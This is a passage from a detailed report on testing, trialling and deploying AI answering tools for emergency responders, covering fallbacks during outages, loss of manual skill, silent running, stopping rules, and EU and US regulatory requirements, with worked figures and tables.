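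In the United Kingdom, a failed switch to a backup made an outage worse. On 25 June 2023, a fault at BT, which connects 999 calls, began at 06:24 and disrupted some calls. Staff couldn't find the cause and tried to move to the backup platform. Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) explains that this attempt failed because the instructions were poor and the team didn't know the process. The fault then grew into a total outage. A later attempt succeeded at 08:50, but the backup struggled with the number of calls until the afternoon. Nearly 14,000 call attempts failed, although the emergency services confirmed no cases of serious harm. The regulator's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) concluded that BT had neither clearly defined and tested procedures nor an adequate backup.

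### Designing the fallback

The agency should set a time limit after which responders stop waiting for the tool. Without one, they have to judge whether a slow answer is about to arrive. The software should measure the time to the complete answer, not to the first word, and treat an empty reply as a failure. The agency could reasonably choose the limit by running the tool on its own network and finding the time by which 99 percent of completed answers have arrived. Responders will occasionally miss an answer that would have appeared a second later. No study cited here has tested such a limit, but the long delays in Oakland and at BT show what can happen when people have to work out what to do next during an outage.

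For chemical leaks, the fallback should be the printed guidebook. It is cheap and needs neither power nor a network, but it is slow to use. Surana and colleagues describe a 400-page manual and estimate that responders may spend a few minutes just identifying a chemical in it or in a database. When a new edition appears, someone has to remove the old copies from every vehicle, or responders may use outdated safety distances. Paper is much less useful for information about shelters and roads, which changes by the hour. The best fallback for that information is a list that the agency regularly saves to its devices, with the time it was saved at the top.

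A named specialist can deal with questions that no document answers. Having one on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time staff, so most agencies would have to share a specialist or use an outside advice line. A specialist who spends four minutes on each call can take 15 calls an hour. In a regional outage, every crew may call at once and overload the specialist, as callers overloaded BT's backup. Crews also need a way to reach the specialist by radio if the phones fail.

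A smaller model on a laptop or tablet can keep working without a connection. When given the right passage, a small free model did as well as a leading one in the disaster tests described earlier, so the device needs its own copy of the documents and good search software. That copy starts to go out of date when the connection drops. The agency also has to test the small model separately, which takes another 473 critical questions for the test that allows one error. The screen should show which model wrote the answer. For a few distance tables, an ordinary searchable copy of the guidebook is cheaper and avoids the risk of made-up numbers.

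Finally, every answer should have a time stamp and an expiry time. The stamp has to give the time of the source, because an answer written at nine o'clock from a three o'clock list is six hours old. To choose the expiry time, the agency can estimate how often the information changes. If changes come at random and m is the average time between them, the chance that information of age t is out of date is

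1 − e^(−t/m)

Suppose a shelter's status changes every 12 hours on average during a storm. A list that is one hour old has an 8 percent chance of being wrong about that shelter. To keep the chance below 1 percent, the answer would have to expire after about seven minutes. For information that changes this fast, the tool needs a live feed, and it should decline to answer if the feed stops. The guidebook's distances stay in force until the next edition, so answers based on them should expire when that edition takes effect.

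When an answer expires, the software should remove it from the screen, since a responder may still be looking at it an hour later. The main drawback of expiry is that the tool will refuse to answer more often, especially if staff forget to renew documents that are still correct. Like the time limit, this method is based on reasoning and has not been tested.

The agency can also check for outdated data automatically. It adds a test record to a feed, under a name no responder would use, and changes its value every hour. Monitoring software then queries the tool for the value every few minutes. A wrong value means the tool is using old data, and the same test detects an outage or a slow response. The agency has to run the test for each feed, because the road feed can stop while the shelter feed is still working.

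### Average and worst-case time to an answer

Suppose the tool responds within the time limit for a share A of questions, and a share r of those responses are refusals. Let t be the average response time, T the time limit and F the average time needed to use the fallback. The average time to an answer is then

A × t + (1 − A) × T + [1 − A(1 − r)] × F

The first two terms are the time spent waiting for the tool. The last is the share of questions that need the fallback, multiplied by the time the fallback takes.

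In this invented example, the tool responds to 98 percent of questions within a 20-second limit, in 8 seconds on average, and declines 15 percent of those. A guidebook lookup takes 120 seconds on average, and the slowest lookup in the agency's drills took 240. The fallback share is 1 − 0.98 × 0.85 = 16.7 percent, so the average time is

0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 20 + 0.167 × 120 ≈ 28 seconds

In the worst case, the crew waits the full 20 seconds and then has the slowest lookup, which makes 260 seconds. The table shows what happens if one thing changes:

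| Situation | Average time | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 28 seconds | 260 seconds |
| Availability of 74.7 percent, as in Copenhagen | 55 seconds | 260 seconds |
| The tool declines 70 percent of questions | 93 seconds | 260 seconds |
| A time limit of 60 seconds | 29 seconds | 300 seconds |
| A second person opens the guidebook at the start | 27 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Guidebook only | 120 seconds | 240 seconds |

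The tool cuts the average time by about three-quarters but makes the worst case 20 seconds longer than using the guidebook alone. The crew avoids this delay if a second person opens the guidebook at the start. Refusals can matter more than downtime. At the strictest confidence threshold in the earlier example, the tool declined 70 percent of questions, which eliminates most of the time saved.

These times don't include checking the answer. If the crew also compares it with the retrieved row, at 33 seconds per check, the average in the first line rises to about 56 seconds.

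The average also treats downtime as evenly spread over the year. Availability of 98 percent could mean one outage of about a week, during which questions take an average of 140 seconds. If the screen shows that the tool is offline, crews can skip the 20-second wait and go straight to the guidebook.

An outdated answer lowers the average answer time because it arrives in 8 seconds and the formula counts it as an answer. The agency therefore has to count outdated answers as errors.

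### Keeping the manual skill

The example assumes that crews can still use the guidebook quickly. If they get out of practice and lookups take twice as long, the average time rises from 28 to 48 seconds and the worst case from 260 to 500.

The best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use software that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study that measured how often doctors working without AI found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The rate was 28.4 percent before their clinics introduced the software and 22.4 percent afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and it included only 19 doctors. The number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly,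 which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. The doctors worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

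| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, though, the result is compatible with a final rate from about 23 to 31 percent, so a loss of up to 5 points is possible. The software hadn't helped these doctors find more growths, and they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced group's result is less certain because three of its doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the removal. Together, the two studies leave open whether months of assistance weaken a skill.

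There is stronger evidence that people do worse immediately after they lose an assistant. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, and 191 of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI for help. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The people who had lost the AI did worse on these and gave up more readily than the rest. This resembles an outage in the middle of a shift, although the participants weren't emergency responders and solving fraction problems is very different from responding to a chemical leak.

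People's scores with an assistant can also overstate what they can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help on logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. The people who asked may have been weaker to begin with, but they also solved an average of 0.22 more puzzles a minute while using AI than they later did unaided. A supervisor who sees only assisted work would overestimate how well the crew will cope in an outage.

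The agency should therefore measure unaided performance by repeating the unaided part of the earlier simulation each year. Each repeat provides the equivalent of about 440 independent answers, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in critical errors from 10 to 17 percent. The procedure for critical questions at a leak also gives staff practice, because one person looks up the distance in the guidebook every time.

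Short drills can test the switch to the fallback. The trainer turns off the tool without warning during an exercise and records how long each crew takes to find a correct answer using the fallback. BT's failed switch is a good reason to have someone who has never made the switch follow the written instructions, and to have every crew use the fallback at the same time. Another drill should leave the tool running but freeze its data, to see whether anyone notices the old time stamp. A 20-minute drill every three months would take 80 hours of staff time a year for 60 responders. No trial cited here shows how often crews need to practise, so the agency should start with a schedule like this and hold drills more often if lookup times or errors rise.

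## Trying the tool in exercises, silent running and limited live use

A tool can pass all the tests and drills described so far without being used on a real incident. An agency can introduce it to real work in five stages. In one of these, called silent running, the tool runs on live incidents but its answers are hidden from responders, so staff can score it without putting anyone at risk.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | What must be true before moving on |
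|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise (staff talk through a scenario) | Questions missing from the approved list, unclear duties, answers that staff misread | Error rates, or how people act under pressure | The tool has passed the agency's own test, and every question has a fallback |
| Full exercise with planted errors | How many errors responders catch against the clock | How often the tool is wrong on real questions | Responders make fewer critical errors with the tool than without it |
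| Silent running | Errors, refusals and outages on real questions | What responders would do with the answers | Critical errors are within the limit, and the tool keeps up with live data |
| Live use for low-harm questions | Whether people use the tool, what they ask and how they check | Whether critical answers are safe | No stopping rule has applied, and staff still check answers |
| Wider use | Performance over months and in rare events | Anything about questions still off the approved list | Each new group of critical questions has had its own exercise and silent run |

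Wrong answers can't hurt the public until live use begins, so the agency should try to find most of the tool's errors before then. Current guidance for emergency managers doesn't make this explicit. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) sets out seven stages of adoption, none of which is silent running. In the "exercise" stage, an agency launches AI in a controlled setting and trains its staff, and in the next stage it expands the uses that worked. An agency that follows this plan should add silent running before it expands.

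### Consulting users and testing a tool

In spring 2025, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran three exercises for the US Department of Homeland Security, in Nashua, New Hampshire (18 March), Boulder, Colorado (8 April) and Seattle. In *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, Betzsold, Otte and colleagues (2025) describe the aim as evaluating emerging technologies, but the exercises did not measure any tool's performance.

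Emergency managers, firefighters, police, utility staff and others worked in small groups. Each group identified problems in their work and designed a technology to solve one of them, choosing from cards that described what it could do, what it looked like and how people would control it. They then discussed how a fully functional version would change their work and how people might misuse it. The groups produced 13 profiles of technologies they would like to have, including software that drafts public alerts and an AI agent that looks for grants. Two profiles are incomplete because the groups ran out of time.

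These exercises couldn't measure an error rate, because the participants were imagining software that worked. They also concerned mitigation, which means reducing damage from future disasters, rather than response. The programme's first year also relied mostly on consultation. In *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research Final Summary Report*, Lesperance, Bartholomew and colleagues (2024) count more than 230 participants from government, universities and private organisations. Consultation on any scale can show what people want and fear, but not whether a product gives the right evacuation distance.

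Consultation is a good way to learn what would stop staff from using a tool. The reason participants gave most often was a lack of skill with the technology. They found tools easiest to use when the tools were part of everyday work, and expected staff to hesitate over one used only in emergencies. This is a good reason to begin live use with routine questions.

It can't show which design works better, though. A Boulder group wanted users to pull information from the tool when they needed it, to avoid being overwhelmed by notifications. A Seattle group wanted the tool to push suggested alerts to managers, and Betzsold and colleagues recommend pushing information in general. Comparing the designs would require building both and measuring what people do with them.

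An agency can turn a tabletop exercise into a small test at little extra cost by having staff put the scenario's questions to the real tool and score its replies against the plan. Even if all of 30 replies are right, the upper bound on the error rate is nearly 10 percent, so the exercise isn't enough to approve a tool. But a few bad replies are enough reason to send the tool back to the vendor before paying for a full exercise.

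### Field tests with scored answers

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested and scored seven AI applications from five organisations. NIST used fixed prompts, "red teams" who tried to make the applications break their rules, and ordinary users as field testers. The field testers used the applications to learn about a television series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip. NIST calls these field conditions "pseudo-real world" because the testers followed set tasks rather than using the applications in their daily lives.

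Annotators examined 508 conversations. NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, where 10 is the highest risk of invalid or unreliable output:

| Application | Fixed prompts, scored by annotators | Red team, scored by annotators | Field testers, scored by annotators | Field testers' own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
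| Meals | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because each row is a different application and task. The fixed prompts made the travel and television applications look less risky than field testing did, and the meal planner more risky. There were only 16 fixed prompts, and one meal prompt asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", so the results probably depended a lot on who wrote the prompts. For travel and meals, the field testers saw less risk than the annotators did. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap is only a rough measure, but an agency shouldn't treat satisfied users as evidence of correct answers.

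Annotators also found real conversations hard to score. In one set of 741 judgments on whether an application had broken its rules, they couldn't decide in 111.

These are single examples without margins of error, on tasks very different from responding to a chemical leak. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the programme doesn't certify products, although later versions should let agencies set their own risk tolerances. For now, an agency can use the same design, in which the same scorers judge one tool on prepared questions, under attack and in ordinary use.

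In August 2026, the Markle Foundation was still developing emergency management pilots with a small group of agencies and had no results to report. The pilots are meant to produce tested workflows and "candid lessons" for other agencies. Publishing error counts as well would make them even more useful.

### What silent running can reveal

Medicine has more experience with silent running, and one hospital's results show why a good test score isn't enough. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On images held back from training, the model had a 0.90 chance of ranking a kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't. From August to December 2020, a separate team ran it on new patients' images while doctors treated those patients without seeing its predictions. On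 these 523 kidneys, that chance was 0.50, the same as tossing a coin.

At the researchers' chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney, so it caught all those that needed surgery. A hospital that checked only for missed cases would have found no errors.

The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had a blockage on the right side. Adjusting for both raised the figure only to 0.51. The main cause was the format of the image files, which were JPEGs in the training data and PNGs in the silent trial. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the figure rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys, where it reached 0.91. They needed the second trial because they had used the first to find and fix the fault.

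An answering tool could fail in the same way if an agency tested it on typed sentences and then connected it to dispatch software that uses capitals and local codes. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on installing models in hospital record systems, recommends silent running to check such connections. Silent running can also reveal that testers chose their cases using information available only after the incident. For example, an agency might draw its chemical questions only from incidents that turned out to be chemical leaks. In practice, the tool will also get questions about a strange smell that turns out to come from a blocked drain.

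Silent running is common enough in medicine to have been reviewed, but practice varies widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 suitable studies among 891 articles. Most reported technical measures like the ones above, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was true at the site. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a project that is drafting formal guidelines, but none exist yet, so an emergency agency will have to write its own plan.

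Image software can run silently on scans that exist anyway, but an answering tool needs somebody to ask it a question. During silent running, staff can take questions from radio traffic, calls to specialists and searches of existing databases, and enter them exactly as the responder worded them. If the tool prompts for a missing fact, such as the size of the spill, staff can supply it only if the responder already knew it. These questions will still differ somewhat from what people would type into the tool, which is one thing staff have to check during live use.

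### How long silent running takes

Suppose responders ask 40 relevant questions a day. Collecting the 300 faultless answers needed for a 1 percent limit would take at least 7.5 days, and the 3,000 for a 0.1 percent limit at least 75. The table shows how realistic complications, each added to those above it, lengthen the run:

| Situation | Useful answers a day | Days to 300 | Days to 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
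| The tool answers every question, and experts can score every answer | 40 | 8 | 75 |
| The tool declines 40 percent of questions | 24 | 13 | 125 |
| Experts can't establish the right answer for a tenth of the rest | 21.6 | 14 | 139 |
| Questions come in groups of five from the same incident | 15.4 | 20 | 195 |

The last row uses the earlier correction for near-duplicate questions, with the same modest ρ of 0.1.

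An agency that wants a separate limit for critical questions needs much more time. If 4 of the 40 daily questions are critical, 300 critical answers take at least 75 days and 3,000 take just over two years. A hazardous-materials team with two relevant questions a week would need almost three years to reach 300. If the vendor changes the model during that time, the count starts again.

A single agency can therefore often use silent running to check a 1 percent limit, but rarely a 0.1 percent limit. Several agencies could pool their results if they use the same version of the tool and the same documents. This would work for questions about the guidebook but not for questions about one county's shelters. An agency can also establish the error rate with its larger prepared test and use the live questions from silent running mainly to check whether that test was realistic.

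Scoring is the main cost. At five minutes an answer, 40 answers take more than three hours of expert time every day.

### Who establishes the right answer

The person who scores an answer shouldn't have worked on the incident, and should write down the correct answer before seeing the tool's. The crew's actions are a poor standard for scoring, because the crew may have been wrong.

For a guidebook question, a specialist looks up the answer in the edition in force that day. For shelters and roads, the software has to save a copy of every feed when each question is asked, because the status may have changed by morning. When the feed is in doubt, someone has to telephone the shelter. For questions that call for judgment, two specialists work out the answer as they did for the prepared test. If they can't agree, the agency should report the question as unresolved instead of dropping it, since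 errors may be especially common among the hardest questions.

Some studies use later events to determine the correct answer. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot that interviews patients before an appointment, and took the final diagnosis from their charts eight weeks later. Kwong and colleagues used whether the child eventually had surgery, which depends on doctors' decisions as well as the condition of the kidney.

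Hindsight is less useful for scoring answers at a gas leak, so scorers should judge each answer by what a competent person could have known when the tool gave it. If the tool returned 0.9 miles and the wind then carried the gas away from the houses, 0.9 miles was still the right answer.

Scorers should normally review the tool's answers after the incident has ended. A scorer who watches live may see that an answer contradicts a crew that is about to make a mistake, and would then have to choose between warning the crew, and so breaking the trial's silence, and saying nothing. If an answer reveals a danger that is still present the next day, the scorer has to report it at once, even if that disrupts the trial.

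### Routine incidents as a stand-in for disasters

A silent run will probably miss the events an agency worries about most. If a county has a major disaster every five years on average, the chance that one begins during a 75-day run is about 4 percent. Even for a year-long run, the chance is only 18 percent.

Routine incidents can test how the tool would handle some parts of a disaster. A small fuel spill requires the same guidebook as a chlorine leak, and a house fire involves the same street names, radios and abbreviations as a wildfire. Winter storms and large festivals add heavier traffic and road closures that change during the day. But none of these reproduces the contradictory bulletins, visiting crews and network failures of a hurricane.

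An agency can partly make up for this by continuing to run the tool silently on critical questions after live use begins for low-harm ones. During a disaster, the software saves the questions and answers, and experts can score them once the emergency is over. Agencies in different regions can also share these records. Twenty counties with the same disaster rate would have about four disasters a year between them, though some of these may be the same hurricane hitting neighbouring counties.

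### Replaying past disasters

In a replay, staff collect the bulletins, feeds and logs from a past disaster and give each one to the tool only at the point in the timeline when it first appeared. They ask the questions responders asked, at the same points, and score the replies against what the documents supported at that time. The replay shows how the tool handles a rapid series of corrections, and staff can repeat it for every new version.

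An exercise using records from a past disaster can't show whether the tool would have improved the outcome. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* reports a similar exercise using the records of 493 past hospital admissions. The model's antibiotic choices agreed with a set of prescribing rules more often than the doctors' choices did. The paper warns against treating this as evidence of patient safety and calls for silent running on new patients next. In an emergency, a different answer might also have led to different actions, and so to questions that nobody asked at the time.

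A replay is misleading if the model was trained on accounts of the disaster. Suppose staff replay a flood up to three in the afternoon and ask which neighbourhoods are in danger. If the training data includes news reports that a levee failed that evening, the model may name the right streets even though nothing in the files points to them. It won't have reports of the outcome during the next flood. Prior knowledge can also cause errors, for example if the tool reports that a shelter is already closed because it closed later that night.

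The risk is real, because leading models can answer most questions about past disasters from memory, as the tests by Chen and colleagues showed.

The best way to make sure a model's training data doesn't include the outcome is to replay a disaster that happened after that data ended. Google's medical chatbot used a model with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, and its trial ran from April to November of that year, so the training data can't include how those patients fared. A replay of Hurricane Isaias, from October 2026, is safe for a model whose training data ended that summer, as long as staff disconnect it from web search. The agency has to ask for the cutoff date again after every update, because a newer model's training data may include the storm.

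For older disasters, staff can ask each question without giving the tool any documents, and discard the questions it answers correctly. They can also change names, times and outcomes in the files. If the edited bulletin says a shelter closes at seven and the tool gives the real time of five, it is relying on memory. Neither check is complete, since a model might recognise a famous storm from its track alone. A good replay score is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on live questions, but a bad score is still a clear reason to hold the tool back.

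### Live use for low-harm questions

Once answers reach responders, people have to be ready to step in. Brodeur and colleagues took thorough precautions when their chatbot interviewed 100 patients by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. Clinic staff had already decided that these patients didn't need emergency care, and the trial excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it if they saw a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked.

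The physicians stopped none of the 100 conversations. By the rule of three, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3 percent. The chatbot may also have made smaller mistakes, which the physicians were supposed to correct with the patient afterwards. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 percent of cases. The trial had no comparison group, and many of the researchers work for Google.

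The trial also combined live use with silent running. Patients and their doctors saw the chatbot's possible diagnoses, but the researchers hid its treatment plans and had specialists compare them with the doctors' plans. The specialists found no significant difference in safety, but rated the chatbot's plans as less practical and less cost-effective. An agency could likewise show staff a tool's answers about which form to use for a spill, while hiding and scoring its answers about evacuation distances.

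Medicine has a reporting guideline for this stage called DECIDE-AI. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts from 20 stakeholder groups helped write it, and it covers usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces its checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Among other things, researchers have to state who will use the system, what they will use it for, and what current practice is. The guideline doesn't set a pass mark, so an agency can use it to plan its records but still has to choose its own limits.

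Live use should begin with questions where a wrong, late or incomplete answer would do only minor harm. People will ask other questions too, so the tool must decline to answer those. California's fire agency, Cal Fire, learned this from its public chatbot. KPBS (2025) reports that about four people tested it before launch, using questions they expected the public to ask. After the launch, reporters found that it couldn't provide evacuation orders. When they asked who issues such orders, it sometimes correctly named law enforcement and sometimes replied that it didn't know. Route Fifty's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) reports that the chatbot also described fire containment inaccurately and didn't reliably list evacuation supplies.

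Cal Fire then began improving the answers by reviewing the questions people had asked. With silent running, it could have done this before the launch, using questions from its telephone lines and website searches.

The agency will learn more from live use if it switches the tool on for randomly chosen shifts rather than all of them. It can then compare shifts with and without the tool, as the Copenhagen and Swedish dispatch trials compared cases with and without help from software. Good results on low-harm questions don't justify showing answers to critical ones. Months of correct replies about forms may make crews less likely to check a distance the tool gives them, so the agency should repeat the simulation with planted errors before it adds any critical questions.

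### When to stop a trial early

The agency should write its stopping rules before each stage and name someone on every shift who can stop the trial without asking permission. The rules below are suggestions based on the reasoning above, not on a study that compared different rules.

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| A second critical error in a silent run designed for 473 answers and one error | Record a failed test, but keep collecting errors. After a fix, start a new count |
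| A responder sees an answer that should have been hidden | Pause the silent run, and check whether anyone acted on the answer |
| The tool answers a critical question in live use that it should have declined | Switch the tool off for everyone until the vendor finds the cause |
| Low-harm errors reach the weekly limit | Return to silent running |
| The vendor changes the model, or the log stops working | Pause until the agency has repeated its tests or restored the log |

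A silent run can continue after the tool has failed, because nobody acts on its answers and each further error helps the vendor find the fault. In live use, a single dangerous answer is enough reason to stop, even if it happened by chance. Pausing a tool that helps with forms loses the agency only some convenience.

Minor errors need a numerical limit, or the trial will stop for every typing mistake. Suppose the tool gives 200 low-harm answers a week, and the agency tolerates errors in 2 percent of them, or about four a week. If the agency stops the trial after any week with ten or more errors, and the true error rate is 2 percent, the chance of a needless stop in a 12-week trial is about 9 percent. If the true rate is 6 percent, the trial has a 77 percent chance of stopping in the first week and 95 percent within two. Lowering the limit to nine errors would detect a bad tool slightly sooner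 but raise the chance of a needless stop to 22 percent.

The agency should collect all the answers it planned for before ending the trial, even if the first 200 are perfect and the vendor's discount is about to end. If it checks the count every evening and stops on the first day the tool seems to meet the limit, each check gives a bad tool another chance to pass by luck.

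## Deciding to deploy, and when to withdraw the tool

When the trials end, an official has to decide which questions responders may ask the tool, and accept the risk in writing. European and American rules govern part of this decision, but neither sets a numerical limit on errors, so the agency has to choose its own limit and show that the tool meets it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has strict requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Those listed in Annex III include software meant to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical help, to set dispatch priorities, or to triage emergency patients.

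A tool that only looks up facts for responders is probably not high-risk, because it doesn't classify calls or dispatch anyone. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) don't specifically discuss such a tool, but they include similar examples. Software that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency is high-risk even though the call-taker makes the decision, while software that transcribes the call and picks out keywords is not. A commander's display that combines data on casualties and toxins is on the list of high-risk uses but is exempt, because it organises existing facts without ranking the patients.

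The European Commission's *Article 6* page limits that exemption to tasks that pose no significant risk of harm, such as narrow or preparatory ones. The vendor has to document why the exemption applies. A tool could lose it through a small change in what people ask. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a list of examples, treats a chatbot that tells a benefits officer an applicant's age as exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's claim as high-risk. In a dispatch centre, staff might go from asking which calls are waiting, which is a question of fact, to asking where to send a crew first, which requires the tool to set a priority.

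Whether a tool counts as high-risk depends on its purpose as well as on how much harm an error could do. A tool that gives the wrong safety distance for a chlorine leak could kill people, yet it may fall outside the high-risk rules. An agency therefore shouldn't accept "not high-risk" as evidence that a tool is safe. The guidelines are also only a draft. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, they have no timetable for adoption and won't be binding even when final.

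The high-risk requirements won't apply to emergency systems until 2 December 2027, under amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 and are reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems already in use by then have longer, and those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, or sooner if their design changes significantly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explains that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

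Once the rules apply, vendors will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override any output and stop the system. The article doesn't set a minimum time for checking or require anyone to measure how many wrong answers overseers catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on vendors doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments described earlier support this criticism, since physicians followed wrong advice even after a 20-hour course on AI.

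The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and makes vendors declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but it gives no number (European Commission, *Article 15*). Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, explain that the Act leaves the level open because it depends on the system's purpose and risks. They expect the coming standards to describe procedures and leave the acceptable error rate to vendors and, ultimately, to enforcement authorities. They also warn that an app for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, could be about 99.8 percent accurate without ever reporting a case, because the disease is rare.

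According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, agencies that use a high-risk system will also have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend it if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents immediately.

### What American federal rules require

The US Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21, 2025) covers federal executive agencies. It doesn't bind state, county or city services, so most American fire departments can use it only as a model. The office replaced its 2024 rules with this memorandum after about a year, so an agency should check for a newer version before relying on it.

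A tool that only answers questions can fall under the memorandum. AI is "high-impact", with or without human oversight, when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, health or public safety. The memorandum presumes that AI used in this way is high-impact in safety-critical functions of emergency services and in work with hazardous chemicals. If a federal crew clears the area out to 0.9 miles because of the tool's answer, the use is high-impact. If the crew takes the distance from the guidebook and uses the tool only to find the page, the agency could argue that the use isn't high-impact, but an official would have to put the reasons in writing.

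| What the tool does | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | US federal memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the downwind distance for a chlorine leak | Probably not high-risk | High-impact if the crew acts mainly on the answer |
| Lists open shelters | Probably not high-risk | High-impact if staff direct people mainly by the answer |
| Flags a call as life-threatening | High-risk | High-impact if the flag largely decides the response |
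| Recommends which crew to send | High-risk | High-impact if the dispatcher acts mainly on the recommendation |

These are interpretations, and an agency should have a lawyer confirm them for its own tool.

Before using a high-impact tool, a federal agency must test it, compare its expected benefits with those of existing procedures, and assess the effects of using it and of not using it. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the tool must examine the assessment, and a named official must accept the risk in writing. An agency that can't inspect the model may either query the tool or send test data to the vendor. Querying is better because it keeps the test questions from the vendor.

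The agency also needs a plan to stop using the tool if it isn't performing "at an appropriate level", which the memorandum again doesn't quantify. Pilots "of limited scale and duration" are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency must still follow the safeguards where practicable. The memorandum doesn't define "limited", so an agency should give every pilot an end date.

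### The evidence file

Under the rules, the agency sets its own error limit, so it needs a file showing how it chose that limit and whether the tool meets it. The file described below combines the main requirements of both sets of rules with the tests from earlier sections, though neither set prescribes it. A vendor's claim should count as evidence only if the agency could check it.

| Item | Who supplies it | What a vendor's claim must include |
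|---|---|---|
| Approved questions and error limits | Agency, before testing | Nothing, since the agency alone sets the limits |
| Legal status | Vendor and the agency's lawyer | The intended use, and written reasons for any exemption |
| Accuracy on prepared questions | Agency | Version, source and number of questions, critical errors, refusals, and who scored the answers |
| Responders using the tool | Agency, perhaps with its neighbours | Results for working responders against the clock, with and without the tool, and the share of planted errors they caught |
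| Silent running | Agency | Results from live incidents, and who established the right answers |
| Outages and fallback | Vendor for outages, agency for fallback | Date and length of every outage |
| Control of changes | Vendor, by contract | Advance notice, and the right to keep the old version during retesting |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | Agency | Access to complete logs, and a separate off switch for each group of questions |
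| Review and signature | Independent reviewer and accountable official | Nothing |

By this standard, a claim of "98 percent accurate" is useless. A useful claim might be that version 4.2 answered 473 questions from three counties' call logs, declined to answer another 80, and made 1 critical error, as scored by two outside specialists. Even this can't replace the agency's own test, because the other counties have different documents, but it can help the agency decide which products to test. Small agencies would benefit most from having someone else evaluate products, such as the independent clearinghouse that Jensen and colleagues propose.

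Here is the file for a hypothetical tool at an American county. Neither the Act nor the memorandum covers this case. The county wants to use the tool for shelter information and chemical evacuation distances, and has set a 1 percent limit on critical errors for each use.

| Evidence | Shelter information | Chemical evacuation distances |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared test | 1 critical error in 473 answers, upper bound just under 1 percent: pass | 4 critical errors in 473 answers, upper bound 1.9 percent: fail |
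| Critical errors in responders' actions | 8 percent without the tool, 3 percent with it: pass | 4.0 percent with the guidebook, 4.3 percent with the tool: fail |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Silent running | No critical errors in 450 answers, which count as about 320 because many came from the same storm: pass | No critical errors in 31 answers, upper bound 9.2 percent: too few to judge |
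| Fallback | Tool declines within five minutes of losing its feed, and staff use a saved list: pass | Current guidebook in every vehicle: pass |
| Decision | Responders may use the answers | Tool declines and opens the guidebook page |

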